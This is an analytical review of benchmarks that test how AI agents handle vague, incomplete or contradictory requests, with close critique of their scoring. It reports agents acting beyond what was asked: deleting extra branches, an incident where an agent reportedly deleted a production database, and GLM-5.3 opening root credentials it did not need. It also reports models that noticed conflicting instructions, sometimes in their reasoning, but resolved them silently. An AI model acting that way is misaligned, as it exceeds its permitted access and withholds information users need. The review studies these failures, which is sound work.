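The team designed many of the gaps to appear only as the agent works. A reader can see that "overcrowded" is vague, but has to look through the database and its documentation to learn that neither defines it. To test whether this exploration matters, Trinh and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the database requests and the question tool, but no access to the databases. Its recall fell from 61% to 11%. Recall fell least for contradictions, probably because both conflicting statements are often in the request itself.

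This is good evidence that Opus 4.6 needed the databases to find most of the gaps. It does not show that the gaps were impossible to notice from the requests alone, since a more cautious model might have asked what "overcrowded" meant before looking anything up. The test covered only one model and no software tasks.

*AMBIG-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou et al., 2025) tests gaps that an agent can notice from the start. GPT-4o shortened 500 real bug reports and feature requests from SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software tasks that people had checked for completeness. The short versions lost much of the technical detail, especially code snippets and error messages. In one experiment, the researchers gave agents either the full or the short version and recorded whether the agents asked any questions in their first three turns.

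| Model and instructions | Asked about short versions | Asked about full versions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, told it may ask if anything is unclear | 56% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, told that questions are critical to success | 82% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, told that questions are critical to success | 94% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder, under either instruction | 0% | 0% |

Llama asked questions almost regardless of what it received, so on the short versions alone it would look better than Sonnet 4. HiL-Bench does not test whether an agent asks when it has no need to. Irrelevant questions lower an agent's precision, but the agent never uses the tool on a task that needs no questions.

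Under the three-turn limit, an agent that studied the code first and asked in its tenth turn would count as having missed the gap. HiL-Bench would give it credit. Vijayvargiya and colleagues' own results show that exploring first led to more efficient questions. When the instructions required questions, Sonnet 4 read the code before asking about what it could not find. It gained nearly as much information from 4.0 questions as Qwen 3 Coder did from 6.0.

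Models can also fill many of the gaps in *AMBIG-SWE* without asking. Sonnet 4 made up for missing details by exploring the code and trying several fixes, and Qwen 3 Coder supplied some from its own knowledge. *AMBIG-SWE* warns that leaked data may have helped some models, since the original reports are public.

Other researchers have tried to build the decision to ask into the agent itself. In *Ask or Assume?* (2026), Edwards and Schuster add a second agent that reviews what the coding agent proposes to do and requests clarification when needed. *CONTRA* (2026) uses this method as a baseline on 419 underspecified programming tasks and 80 complete ones, allowing at most five questions before the agent writes its final program. *SWE-Clar* (2026) sets no limit on the number of questions, but the agent must declare that it has finished asking before it starts to code. This rule suits a contractor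 who must agree a specification in advance, but it prevents the agent from asking about gaps it discovers while coding, which is the situation HiL-Bench was built to test.

### Training a model to ask

Trinh and colleagues also trained Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open model, to ask better questions. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and learns from numerical rewards. The model gained 0.3 for each question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end of the task, it also received a reward equal to the share of gaps it had found, from 0 to 1. It received no reward for solving the task.

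They trained separate versions on 120 database tasks and 120 software tasks and tested each on 30 others of the same kind.

| Tasks | Ask-F1 before and after | Pass@3 before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Database | 18% → 46% | 11% → 24% |
| Software | 4% → 21% | 1% → 7% |

Each version also improved on the other kind of task, though by less. HiL-Bench presents this as the strongest evidence that the model learned a general skill. The gains in Ask-F1 are large, but with 30 test tasks, the rise in pass@3 amounts to about four more database tasks and two more software tasks.

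A simpler explanation is that the model learned to ask more readily. In a task with four gaps, a question that closes a new gap earns 0.3 plus 0.25 for the larger share found. If *q* is the chance that a question will do so, asking raises the expected reward when

0.55*q* > 0.1 × (1 − *q*),

which is true for any *q* above about 15%. A model trained this way should ask even when it thinks the question is probably irrelevant. Precision also rose on the test tasks, so the model did not simply ask at random. But all those tasks had gaps too, and the results do not show whether it would leave a user with a complete request in peace.

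### Scores of later models

By 5 December 2026, scores on the leaderboard that Trinh and colleagues publish had risen greatly. Muse Wonder 1.0 was first with 79.7%, then Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3% and Grok 4.7 with 76.0%. OpenAI's highest-scoring model, GPT-6.1 Terra, had 68.0%. These scores appear to be pass@3, since most of them correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 300.

The best score is about the same as the 80% that Opus 4.6 averaged in the original study when it had every answer. The paper's claim that no frontier model recovers more than a fraction of its full performance is therefore out of date. The size of the remaining gap is unclear, because the newer models might solve more than 80% if they had every answer.

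The improvement per gap may be smaller than the improvement in pass@3. If a task has four independent gaps and the model makes no other errors, a pass@3 of 38% means the model closes about 62% of gaps in each run, and a pass@3 of 80% means it closes about 80% of them.

Comparisons with the original results need care because some leaderboard scores are much higher. Opus 4.6 scores 38.3% on the leaderboard but averages 24% in the paper, and Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 20% to 35.3%. The two GPT models' scores barely changed. Scale does not explain the difference. The text beside the scores still lists Opus 4.6 as the best model, at 24%.

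Some of the progress may also come from familiarity with the test. Scale has released 200 of the 300 tasks, and developers can train models on them or on similar ones, as Scale did with Qwen. Newer models may be better at guessing, too. The 5% limit applied to the reference models, and the leaderboard shows only scores achieved with the question tool. Running the newer models without the tool would show how much of their success depends on asking.

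### No credit for a good assumption

HiL-Bench's rules against lucky guesses also exclude most of the gaps that a competent assistant would fill without asking. For example, if a request leaves out the number of retries, a developer might choose three, mention it and move on. Trinh and colleagues excluded that gap because the choice is so easy. In the gaps they kept, a model that guesses wrong fails even if it states its assumption, because the grader checks only the finished code or query and the questions the model asked.

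Every gap meets the criticality criterion, so an agent never has to decide whether a gap is worth a question. The team designed the gaps so that a guess is unlikely to be right and a wrong guess has serious consequences. The agent only has to notice the gap, check that the answer isn't in its environment and phrase the question well. A low score is good evidence that an agent lacks at least one of these useful skills. But an agent with a high score could still bother its users with questions about minor details such as retries and port numbers.

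Zhou's planning tasks come closer to testing that choice. They include facts that would change the best plan and similarly worded facts that would not. Four frontier models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of those that did not.

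## Graded wordings of one task (UnderSpecBench and AM-Bench)

*LHAW* and HiL-Bench compare a task that has gaps with the same task without them. Grading requests from easy to hard also requires versions in between. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) provides these in UnderSpecBench, a benchmark that has 32 wordings of each of its 69 tasks. The software environment and the correct outcome stay the same across a task's wordings.

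The tasks come from software operations, such as deleting old branches (separate lines of work in a code project), rolling back releases and silencing alerts. Small misunderstandings in this work can do a lot of damage. Ji and colleagues cite a 2026 incident at the company PocketOS, where an agent working on a test system reportedly deleted the production database and its backups.

### Thirty-two versions of one request

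Each task has 32 wordings, which vary in three ways. Intent clarity (S0 to S3) is how plainly the request states the action. Target certainty (B0 to B3) is how precisely it identifies the object to act on. Potential damage, which the paper calls blast radius, has two levels. At R0 the system is contained, and at R1 it is a shared or production system where a mistake affects other people and nobody can undo it. The researchers wrote the clearest wording by hand and produced the other 31 by swapping phrases.

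The table applies the level definitions to an invented example in which a project has three temporary branches (temp/login-test, temp/login-fix and temp/payments) and the user wants only the first deleted.

| Levels | Request |
|---|---|
| S0, B0, R0 | Delete the branch temp/login-test from the practice repository. |
| S0, B1, R0 | Delete the temporary login branch from the practice repository. |
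| S0, B3, R0 | Delete the old one from the practice repository. |
| S3, B0, R0 | Release day, and temp/login-test is in the way in the practice repository. Deal with it. |
| S0, B0, R1 | Delete the branch temp/login-test from the repository that the whole company releases from. |
| S3, B3, R1 | Release day, and the old one is in the way in the repository that the whole company releases from. Deal with it. |

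The correct action is the same in every row, but nothing in the last request points to temp/login-test, so an agent that receives it should ask which branch the user means.

A program compares the environment before and after each run. It records a safe success if the agent did what the user intended and nothing more, a wrong target if the agent changed some other object, and excessive scope if it did something broader or more destructive than necessary, such as deleting all three branches. If the agent took no action that the program recognises, an LLM judge reads its last message and labels it a clarifying question, a refusal or a deferral, such as a plan or a dry run. A person who checked 100 of these labels agreed with 85 and found seven of the other 15 cases unclear.

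The two kinds of violation overlap heavily. With DeepSeek-V4, for example, 31.8% of runs hit a wrong target and 44.4% had excessive scope, but only 46.3% had at least one of these violations, so 29.9% had both. Nearly every run that hit a wrong target therefore also had excessive scope, and adding the two rates would count most of the runs with violations twice.

### A violation rate with two denominators

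The paper's abstract reports violations in 55.8–67.8% of runs, while its introduction gives the same range as a share of the runs in which the agent acted. The results for each configuration show that the introduction is correct. A configuration is a model paired with a harness, the software that runs the model and gives it tools.

| Harness and model | Acted | Safe success | Any violation | Violations as a share of runs with action | Asked | Deferred |
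|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 19.8% | 27.9% | 58.5% | 38.3% | 10.4% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 25.3% | 32.2% | 56.0% | 10.5% | 25.7% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4 | 83.0% | 36.8% | 46.3% | 55.8% | 1.7% | 4.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 21.4% | 27.0% | 55.8% | 44.5% | 7.0% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 15.5% | 32.6% | 67.8% | 31.8% | 18.6% |

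The share of all runs that violated a boundary ranged from 27.0% for Claude Code with Haiku to 46.3% for DeepSeek-V4. Counting only runs in which the agent acted changes the ranking. The two agents then look equally careful, because DeepSeek-V4 acted far more often. The rate across all runs should matter more to a company deciding which agent to run on its servers.

Another column in the paper can't match its definition, which is runs in which the agent neither took the intended action nor violated anything. Adding it to the safe successes and violations gives a total between 115% and 121% for every configuration. The numbers would make sense if the column counted all runs without the intended action, including those in which the agent changed something else.

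Refusals were rare, at 2.5% or less. Whether a hesitant agent asked a question depended on the harness as well as the model. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own Codex harness but in only 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after a dry run. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by offering a dedicated tool for it. Asking a question does not count towards safe success.

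The agents ran without anyone approving their commands, and the models are small or fairly cheap, well behind the best of December 2026. Models are also quick to act when requests aren't vague. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* tested five models on 200 coding tasks that required no change to the code, and the models proposed undesirable changes in 35% to 65% of cases. Telling them to reproduce the reported bug first reduced the problem, but it also made them hold back when a partly fixed bug still needed work.

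### Whether the levels form an order

An unclear target did the most harm, based on a comparison of the clearest and vaguest levels on each axis. The last column is the share of runs in which the model acted, multiplied by the share of those runs that were not safe successes.

| Axis, from first to last level | Acted | Safe success when the agent acted | Violations in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
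| Intent clarity | 72.3% → 58.5% | 50.9% → 29.4% | 35% → 41% |
| Target certainty | 70.9% → 59.5% | 67.9% → 8.6% | 23% → 54% |
| Potential damage | 65.5% → 64.0% | 42.4% → 43.0% | 38% → 36% |

These averages give extra weight to DeepSeek-V4, which has more scored runs. Agents became slightly less likely to act as the target grew vaguer, but their actions became so much worse that violations more than doubled. On the intent axis, the two effects nearly cancelled out.

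The results at the first and last levels do not show whether each level is harder than the one before. Designers who set labels such as S0 to S3 in advance assume that it is, whereas *LHAW* sorted its versions by what agents did in trials. One way to check is to see whether agents act less often at each level, as they should if they notice that they have less information. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of runs where the agent acted from one level to the next.

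| Harness and model | S0 to S1 | S1 to S2 | S2 to S3 | B0 to B1 | B1 to B2 | B2 to B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Haiku 4.5 | +2.9 | −30.2 | +10.6 | −19.9 | +1.0 | −6.2 |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | +5.4 | −14.0 | −9.6 | −7.2 | −1.4 | −4.4 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4 | −4.3 | −1.7 | +0.5 | +0.9 | +0.3 | −2.8 |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | −2.5 | −23.6 | +8.1 | −13.0 | −11.9 | −4.0 |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | −12.7 | −2.8 | −10.5 | +0.2 | −6.8 | −1.4 |

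Only one configuration acted less often at every step of the intent axis, and only two did on the target axis. Some of the reversals are a percentage point or less and could be noise, but Haiku acted much more often at S3 than at S2 in both harnesses. In Claude Code, its rate of asking rose from 30.2% to 33.9% and then to 63.1% at S2, but fell to 49.6% at S3. If S2 were the medium tier and S3 the hard one, Haiku would be more cautious on medium requests than on hard ones.

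Ji and colleagues' explanation is that an agent that finds three matching branches can ask which one the user means, but a very vague intent leaves it with nothing specific to ask. The results on the target axis fit this explanation, since the rate of asking rose at every level. The design of the intent axis also complicates the result. Its higher levels remove context and add hints that the system is in production, so agents may have asked questions at S2 because the request sounded dangerous rather than because it was unclear.

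The same mixture could partly hide the effect of potential damage. If a request at S3 already suggests a production system, moving from R0 to R1 adds little information. Only the wording changes, so an agent that inspects the environment finds the same files at both levels. The result is still worrying, because agents hardly reacted when told that a mistake would be serious, but it does not show that they would ignore signs of danger in the environment itself.

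Wording also matters less than the kind of system the agent is working on. Excessive scope occurred in 14.4% of runs on issue tracking and similar team administration, and in 77.2% of runs on infrastructure, capacity and monitoring, where one setting can affect many services. The difference is 63 percentage points, compared with about 30 between B0 and B3. The 77.2% may rest on few tasks, since the paper lists seven in that group in one place and counts three in another. Even so, sorting these prompts into tiers by wording alone would put routine and hazardous tasks in the same tier.

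Success can fall from one level to the next even when no information is missing. Qu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *VAGUEBENCH*, shortened 1,303 instructions for simulated household robots, such as "Pick up the knife, cut the bread" to "cut the bread". They kept only the pairs where annotators agreed unanimously that the short version meant the same and was still unambiguous. Across six agents, mostly built on models from 2024 and 2025, the success rate fell by 19.65% in relative terms, which would take an agent from 50% to about 40%. Any benchmark whose vaguer levels are also shorter needs a control like this to show that missing information caused the whole drop.

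### Four clarity levels for phone agents

*AmbiBench* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets levels in advance for agents that operate phone apps. Its example is a McDonald's order by someone who wants a Filet-O-Fish meal with a medium Coke Zero and no ice.

| Level | What the request contains |
|---|---|
| Detailed | The whole order and the steps to place it in the app |
| Standard | The whole order, without most of the steps |
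| Incomplete | "Order a Filet-O-Fish Meal in the McDonald's app" |
| Ambiguous | "Order a hamburger meal" |

Only the lower two levels leave out information. The difference between Detailed and Standard tests whether an agent can plan its own route through the app, so the four levels do not measure a single quantity. They also do not all cover the same tasks. A task with no options to leave out has no Incomplete version, so that level lacks the simplest tasks, which may explain part of any drop in performance there.

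The agent AutoGLM completed 65.2% of the Detailed tasks and none of the Ambiguous ones. Some agents with no complete successes still met a high share of the individual requirements at the lower levels, which Sun and colleagues attribute to guessing. In the McDonald's example, an agent that ordered the right meal with the wrong drink and ice would meet one of three requirements and get 33% partial credit, even though the customer might send the order back.

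The team also made guessing harder by ensuring that whenever a request omits a detail, the hidden answer differs from the app's default. If the app offers ordinary Coke, for example, the customer wants Coke Zero. This stops an agent from passing by accepting whatever is on the screen, but it also means the most sensible guess is always wrong. App defaults usually suit many customers, so the benchmark overstates how often guessing without asking would disappoint real customers.

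The same rule weakens an experiment on the value of asking questions. The team took Incomplete tasks that an agent called Fairy had completed and reran them with its question function switched off. Success fell from 100% to zero. A large fall was almost certain because the experiment used only tasks Fairy had already solved, and the defaults were wrong by design.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between Incomplete and Ambiguous can be fluid. They rate task difficulty separately, by the number of requirements. Simple tasks have one or two, medium tasks have three or four, and hard tasks have five or more.

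### Missing and ambiguous goals, context and constraints

*AM-Bench*, from October 2026, groups altered requests by the kind of information affected rather than by how clear they are. Its 48 tasks, adapted from two agent benchmarks, include office reports, file handling and software repair. Each task has a full version and six altered ones, each of which makes the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or missing. GPT-5.6 Sol drafted the altered versions, and the researchers reviewed them. They ran five models in each of four harnesses three times on every version, for a total of 20,160 runs.

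Completion means the agent produced the required result and took the required steps. Compliance means it stayed within the restrictions of the full version. Success requires both. Nobody answered the agents' questions.

| Version | Completion | Compliance | Success | Asked a question | Tokens used (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – | 107 |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% | 127 |
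| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% | 120 |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% | 181 |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% | 166 |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% | 126 |
| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 138 |

Unclear goals and context mostly stopped agents from finishing, while unclear constraints hardly affected completion but led agents to break rules. A single success rate would hide this difference. Agents used the most tokens (the units of text that models process) when the context was unclear, probably because they searched through several possible sources of data.

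Completion falls when the goal is ambiguous or missing partly because of the scoring. In one full request, the agent has to submit the number of lines in a file. The ambiguous version asks it to "pick a suitable summary" of the file, but the grader still checks for the line count. An agent that wrote a good paragraph about the contents would fail despite doing what the request asked. *LHAW* would probably have discarded that version as a new task. The missing-goal version names the file and some restrictions but contains no task, so the only sensible response is to ask what the user wants.

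Changes to the context can also remove other information, such as the required output format. In a sales-report task, the full request names the authoritative source and includes a sample output with the exact field names. The ambiguous version is vague about the source and omits the sample, so an agent could find the right figures and still submit them in the wrong format.

Missing information led to less success than ambiguous information in all three groups. This order is more consistent than that of UnderSpecBench's intent levels, but it does not hold for every system. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did slightly better with missing context than with ambiguous context, and agents in the NullClaw harness did 6.7 percentage points better.

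GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success on full requests but came fourth and fifth out of five on the altered versions, where DeepSeek-V4-Flash led with 24.8%. Speed affected the ranking because every run had a 300-second limit. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ran out of time in 17.5% of its altered runs, compared with 0.3% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

To estimate how much answers would have helped, the researchers took each run in which an agent asked a question and replaced its result with the same system's average on the full version. For missing goals, this raised success from 12.5% to 36.6%, above the 31.6% estimated for ambiguous goals. An absent goal is easier to notice than a vague one, so agents asked about it more than twice as often. For missing constraints, success rose only from zero to 3.2%, because agents hardly ever asked. The estimates are generous, since they assume the answer to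 one question supplies everything the request left out, and they ignore any violation the agent committed before it asked.

### Breaking rules that nobody stated

In one of the tasks behind the zero for missing constraints, the agent has to find three times for a customer meeting and draft the invitation. Two of its tools open a "readiness profile" and a "validation packet". The full request forbids access to either, and the tool descriptions also warn that both contain private or protected information and are not needed.

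The version with missing constraints removes the ban and the warnings and tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful" before finishing. The grader still counts opening either one as a violation. Software tests can contain hidden requirements too, but this grader penalises the agent for something the request invites it to do.

All of the roughly 2,230 runs that completed a task with missing constraints broke at least one restriction. About 135 runs complied with every restriction, but none of them completed the task. If finishing and complying were independent, about 105 runs should have done both. In the scheduling task, the invitation to use the material comes just before the final submission, so an agent that gives up early complies by accident. Detailed records for one configuration, GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness, fit this explanation. The agent complied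 without finishing in 3.5% of its runs, and it asked no questions in any of those runs.

There is a reasonable case for holding agents responsible anyway. People seldom list everything an assistant must not touch, and they expect it to use some sense. One task asks the agent to create a storage bucket, which holds files in the cloud. In all three runs with no restriction in the request, GLM-5.3 in Codex opened an account profile and a packet of root credentials, which give complete control of a system. It opened neither in its three runs on the full version, and it completed the task every time, so it did not need them. Security engineers call the relevant rule the principle of least privilege, which is to take only the access that a job requires.

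But that argument works only for limits an agent can infer. The term "root credentials" is itself a warning, but "readiness profile" could mean almost anything, and an agent can find out whether the profile is private only by opening it, which is already a violation. Another designer could just as easily write a hidden rule that the agent must read the validation packet before submitting. No agent could satisfy both rules without some indication of which one applied. An agent that ignored the user's invitation for no visible reason would also be failing to follow instructions.

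The zero therefore comes mostly from how the researchers built this condition and is weak evidence of how careful the agents were. The 46.6% compliance with ambiguous constraints is somewhat better evidence, since the request in the scheduling task still forbids retrieving clearly secret material. Even there, the tool descriptions present the profile and the packet as part of the normal submission process.

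A fairer version would leave out the invitation, show the request and tool descriptions to people who do such work, and ask which tools they would open. If most would avoid a tool, an agent that opens it has been careless. If most would open it, the request should state the restriction. The grader could also distinguish an agent that opens a file, sees a password and stops from one that goes on to use the password.

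UnderSpecBench's unstated limits mostly pass this test. Someone who asks for one branch to be deleted almost never wants the others deleted too, and an agent that finds three possible branches can see that it doesn't know which one the user meant, so it can ask or leave all three alone. In the scheduling task, the agent gets no sign that there is anything to ask about.

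## Instructions that contradict each other (ConInstruct)

When a request contains both of the conflicting instructions, a model can find the contradiction by reading carefully. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models notice such contradictions and, separately, whether they tell the user.

ConInstruct started with 100 short tasks, such as writing an email to ask a software developer for a product demonstration. GPT-4o expanded them to about 139 words by adding constraints on content, keywords, phrases, length, format and style. It then wrote further constraints that each contradicted an existing one. Two annotators corrected the results, and a third removed unreasonable ones.

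ConInstruct covers nine types of conflict. Six are between constraints of the same type, and three are between a phrase constraint and a keyword, content or style constraint.

| Type | One demand | The other demand |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Include national parks | Leave out any mention of national parks |
| Length | Five paragraphs of at least 80 words each | At most 300 words in total |
| Keyword and phrase | Avoid the word "unforgettable" | Open with "Embark on an unforgettable journey" |
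| Phrase and style | Include "Hey buddy, this is gonna be awesome!" | Keep a formal tone |

Adding one new constraint to the end of a full version gave 864 prompts with a single conflict. Other prompts have up to six.

### One prompt, two scores

The full version of the email task requires exactly five sentences. In the altered version, a line at the end requires at least ten.

To score detection, the researchers show a model the prompt and ask whether it contains constraints that cannot all be satisfied. The correct answer is YES for the altered version and NO for the full one. To score resolution, they send the altered version as an ordinary request, and GPT-4o sorts the reply into one of four classes.

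| Reply | Class |
|---|---|
| A five-sentence email and no comment | Conflict not acknowledged |
| A question about which length the user wants | Clarification requested |
| A note that the email keeps to five sentences, then the email | Resolved openly |
| A refusal for some unrelated reason | Other |

A model that answers YES to the first question and then writes the email without comment gets full marks for detection but is placed in the worst class for resolution. When the prompt included a second conflict about the opening words, GPT-4o wrote the email without comment, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet named both contradictions and asked what to do.

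The second conflict shows how hard it is to write a true contradiction. The email must begin "I hope this message finds you well" and also start with an apology or an expression of regret, but "I hope this message finds you well, and I am sorry to trouble you" arguably does both.

### Most models can detect a conflict when asked

DeepSeek-R1 had the highest average F1 for detecting contradictions, 91.5%, followed by Claude 4.5 Sonnet with 87.3%. GPT-4o scored 84.9%. F1 combines precision and recall as in HiL-Bench, but here precision is the share of YES answers that are correct, and recall is the share of contradictory prompts that get a YES.

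ConInstruct reports a score of about 50% for random guessing, but a model that always answered YES would score higher. With 100 contradictory prompts and 100 clean ones, its precision would be 50% and its recall 100%, for an F1 of 67%. Gemini 1.5 Flash averaged 67.1%, so it may hardly have distinguished contradictory prompts from clean ones.

Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored exactly 88.5% on five of the nine types. That is the F1 of a model that finds all 100 conflicts and also reports one in 26 of the 100 clean prompts:

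2 × 100 / (2 × 100 + 26) = 88.5%.

Its other four scores are also consistent with 26 false alarms. They imply that it found at least 95% of the conflicts of every type and that most of the points it lost were on clean prompts. Some of those alarms may have been justified, since GPT-4o put six types of constraint into each clean prompt and the annotators could have missed a conflict.

The paper concludes that conflicts between rules of different types are harder to detect than conflicts within one type. This was true of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose F1 fell to 60.3% when a keyword rule contradicted a phrase rule. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the difference is small and comes mainly from the scoring. Its lowest F1 was 83.6%, on conflicts between phrase and style rules, even though it found 69 of the 70. There were fewer conflicts of this type, so the same false alarms lowered its F1 more.

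### Far fewer tell the user

The next table compares four models' detection of conflicts with how they responded when given the prompts as ordinary requests. The last three columns cover 100 replies per model to prompts with one to six conflicts.

| Model | Detection F1 | Asked | Resolved openly | Said nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.6% | 30% | 41% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 85.0% | 11% | 13% | 72% |
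| GPT-4o | 84.9% | 4% | 0% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 74.1% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The first three models detected conflicts almost equally well but differed greatly in how often they disclosed them. Claude 4.5 Sonnet alerted the user most often on prompts with one or two conflicts, but did so in only 45% of cases, asking for clarification in 36% and resolving the conflict openly in 9%.

An instruction to check for conflicts and ask about them made models disclose far more, but it also made them ask about clean prompts.

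| Model | Asked about one conflict, without → with the instruction | Asked about clean prompts, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% → 96% | 40% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% → 96% | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% → 82% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2% → 84% | 22% |

How much this matters depends on how common contradictions are. If 10 of every 100 requests contained a conflict, GPT-4o would ask a question on 9.6 of those and on 36 of the 90 clean ones, so almost 80% of its questions would be unnecessary.

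### Two roles with equal authority (Silent Arbitration)

In ConInstruct, a model might have read the added line as a correction, and models were more likely to satisfy whichever of two conflicting constraints came later. *Silent Arbitration* (Lee, Kum and colleagues, 2026) gave a model less reason to read one instruction as a correction of the other. It assigned the model two opposed roles in one set of standing instructions, with equal authority and no rule for choosing between them.

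The team used eight pairs of roles. In one, the model is both a buyer who wants to pay as little as possible and a seller who wants the highest price. Others pair a risk-taker with a risk-avoider, or a supportive ally with a critic. Each pair came with 20 tasks, 10 favouring each role, and the team varied the order and framing of the roles. The models, all small or mid-sized, were Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

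When asked directly whether the two roles were compatible, the models acknowledged a conflict in 72% of responses. While doing the tasks, they stated the conflict in 22% of responses, mentioned some tension in 36% and gave no sign of it in 42%. The gap was largest for Llama, which acknowledged the conflict in nearly every direct check but rarely during a task. Gemini disclosed it most often.

Comparing the 72% from the direct check with the 22% from the tasks overstates the gap, because the LLM judge applied a stricter standard to the tasks. A task reply counted towards the 22% only if it stated that the roles conflicted or could not both be satisfied, whereas saying that the roles were "in tension" was enough in the direct check. Including task replies that mentioned tension raises the 22% to 58%, which is 14 points below the direct check. The instructions also told models to answer as a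 single person, so pointing out the conflict would have meant stepping out of character.

The replies took one side in 45% of cases, blended the roles in 30% and presented each in turn in 23%. Only 2% refused or asked which role to follow. Blended answers often favoured one side. The judge placed 35% of them away from the midpoint, and a second judge placed 54% away from it. In the buyer-and-seller pair, 62% of blended answers leaned towards the buyer.

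Larger, more recent models seem to tell users about conflicts more often. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 86 everyday tasks with a simulated user. When requirements conflicted, most GPT and Claude models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, explained the conflict and offered a feasible alternative. Smaller GPT and Claude models did so less consistently, and models from Qwen and Google more often changed or broke a requirement without making that clear.

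Agents may disclose fewer conflicts simply because they reply with actions. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents on conflicts between a user's stored preferences and the instructions for a procedure. Across 1,383 runs, agents described the conflict in 5.1% and stopped to ask in 5.9%. Of the runs where they resolved it by calling a tool, 98.8% contained no text. A test of disclosure therefore has to give agents a place to report the conflict.

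A correct YES does not show that a model would have noticed the conflict while working, because the question prompts it to look for one. Reasoning traces, the working that a model writes before its answer, give better evidence. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) studied documents that contradicted what models had learned in training. Gemini and two open-weight models noted the conflict substantially more often in their reasoning than in their explanations to the user, so in at least some cases they noticed the conflict but did not tell the user.

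### Measuring how hard a contradiction is

The number of conflicts is easy to count, but it could mislead a designer because it affects the two scores differently. More conflicts leave more demands unmet but also give a model more chances to notice that something is wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet acknowledged a conflict in 32% of replies to prompts with one or two conflicts and in 64% of replies to prompts with five or six. A prompt with six conflicts could therefore belong in an easier tier for disclosure than a prompt with one.

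He and colleagues tested how the order of two conflicting constraints matters, but not the distance between them, so distance needs its own experiment. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) describes a suitable design. A puzzle contains a five-step chain of if-then rules, a line before or after the chain that contradicts a middle step, and a varying number of irrelevant rules. Adding irrelevant rules also lengthens the prompt, so a designer should compare two prompts of equal length, one with the irrelevant rules between the conflicting constraints and one with them outside.

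One side of a contradiction can also be outside the prompt, as in some HiL-Bench examples. *PACE* (Kim, Jang and Kim, 2026) includes requests such as finding a seafood restaurant for a meal with a friend, when the user's personal records mention the friend's shellfish allergy. On average, about four of the roughly 2,035 facts in the records matter to a request. A model may fail such a request because it never retrieved the fact about the allergy, so these requests test search as well as the ability to notice conflicts.

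*ConInstruct* excludes partial conflicts, such as a request for a "brief" email of 150 to 200 words, because people disagree about whether they are conflicts at all. *RefusalBench* (2025) grades contradictions in source passages by whether the question still has an answer. If a passage gives a distance as approximately 120 miles and then as exactly 121, a model can still answer whether it is over 100. But a model should decline to name a car's colour when a witness first calls it blue and later swears it was green.

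Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, measure partial conflicts by experiment. Their example is a response of at least 300 words that never repeats a word. They give a model the same task with only two of its instructions at a time and record how often it breaks at least one. For a prompt with *k* instructions, the conflict score is

*c* = (sum of *c*ᵢⱼ over all *i* ≠ *j*) / *k*,

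where *c*ᵢⱼ is the failure rate for instructions *i* and *j*. The paper defines *c*ᵢⱼ as a count of failed responses, but its published averages fit a rate. The sum includes each pair twice, once in each order.

Suppose a prompt asks for at least 300 words, no repeated words and no commas. If the model fails the first and second together every time, the first and third 20% of the time, and the second and third 30% of the time, the score is 2 × (1 + 0.2 + 0.3) / 3 = 1.0.

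For Llama-3.3-70B, the average score rose steeply with the number of instructions, *k*. The researchers took this as a sign that inherent conflicts help explain why models follow a smaller share of longer lists. But each instruction belongs to *k* − 1 pairs, so the score would grow with *k* even if the average pair were no harder, and dividing it by *k* − 1 removes the rise.

| Instructions | Average conflict score | Score divided by *k* − 1 |
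|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| 6 | 1.17 | 0.23 |
| 8 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 2.03 | 0.23 |

The score also includes failures on instructions that are hard on their own. In prompts with two instructions, Llama followed 88% of the instructions. If its failures were independent, it would break at least one instruction in 23% of responses (1 − 0.88²), which would account for almost all of the 0.24 score.

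Among prompts with the same number of instructions, a higher score did go with lower compliance. The correlation was −0.79 for two instructions and −0.37 for ten. Elder and colleagues suggest that conflicts among three or more instructions may be one reason the correlation weakens. For example, a text can meet any two of these requirements but not all three: exactly ten sentences, at least 20 words in each sentence, and at most 150 words in total.

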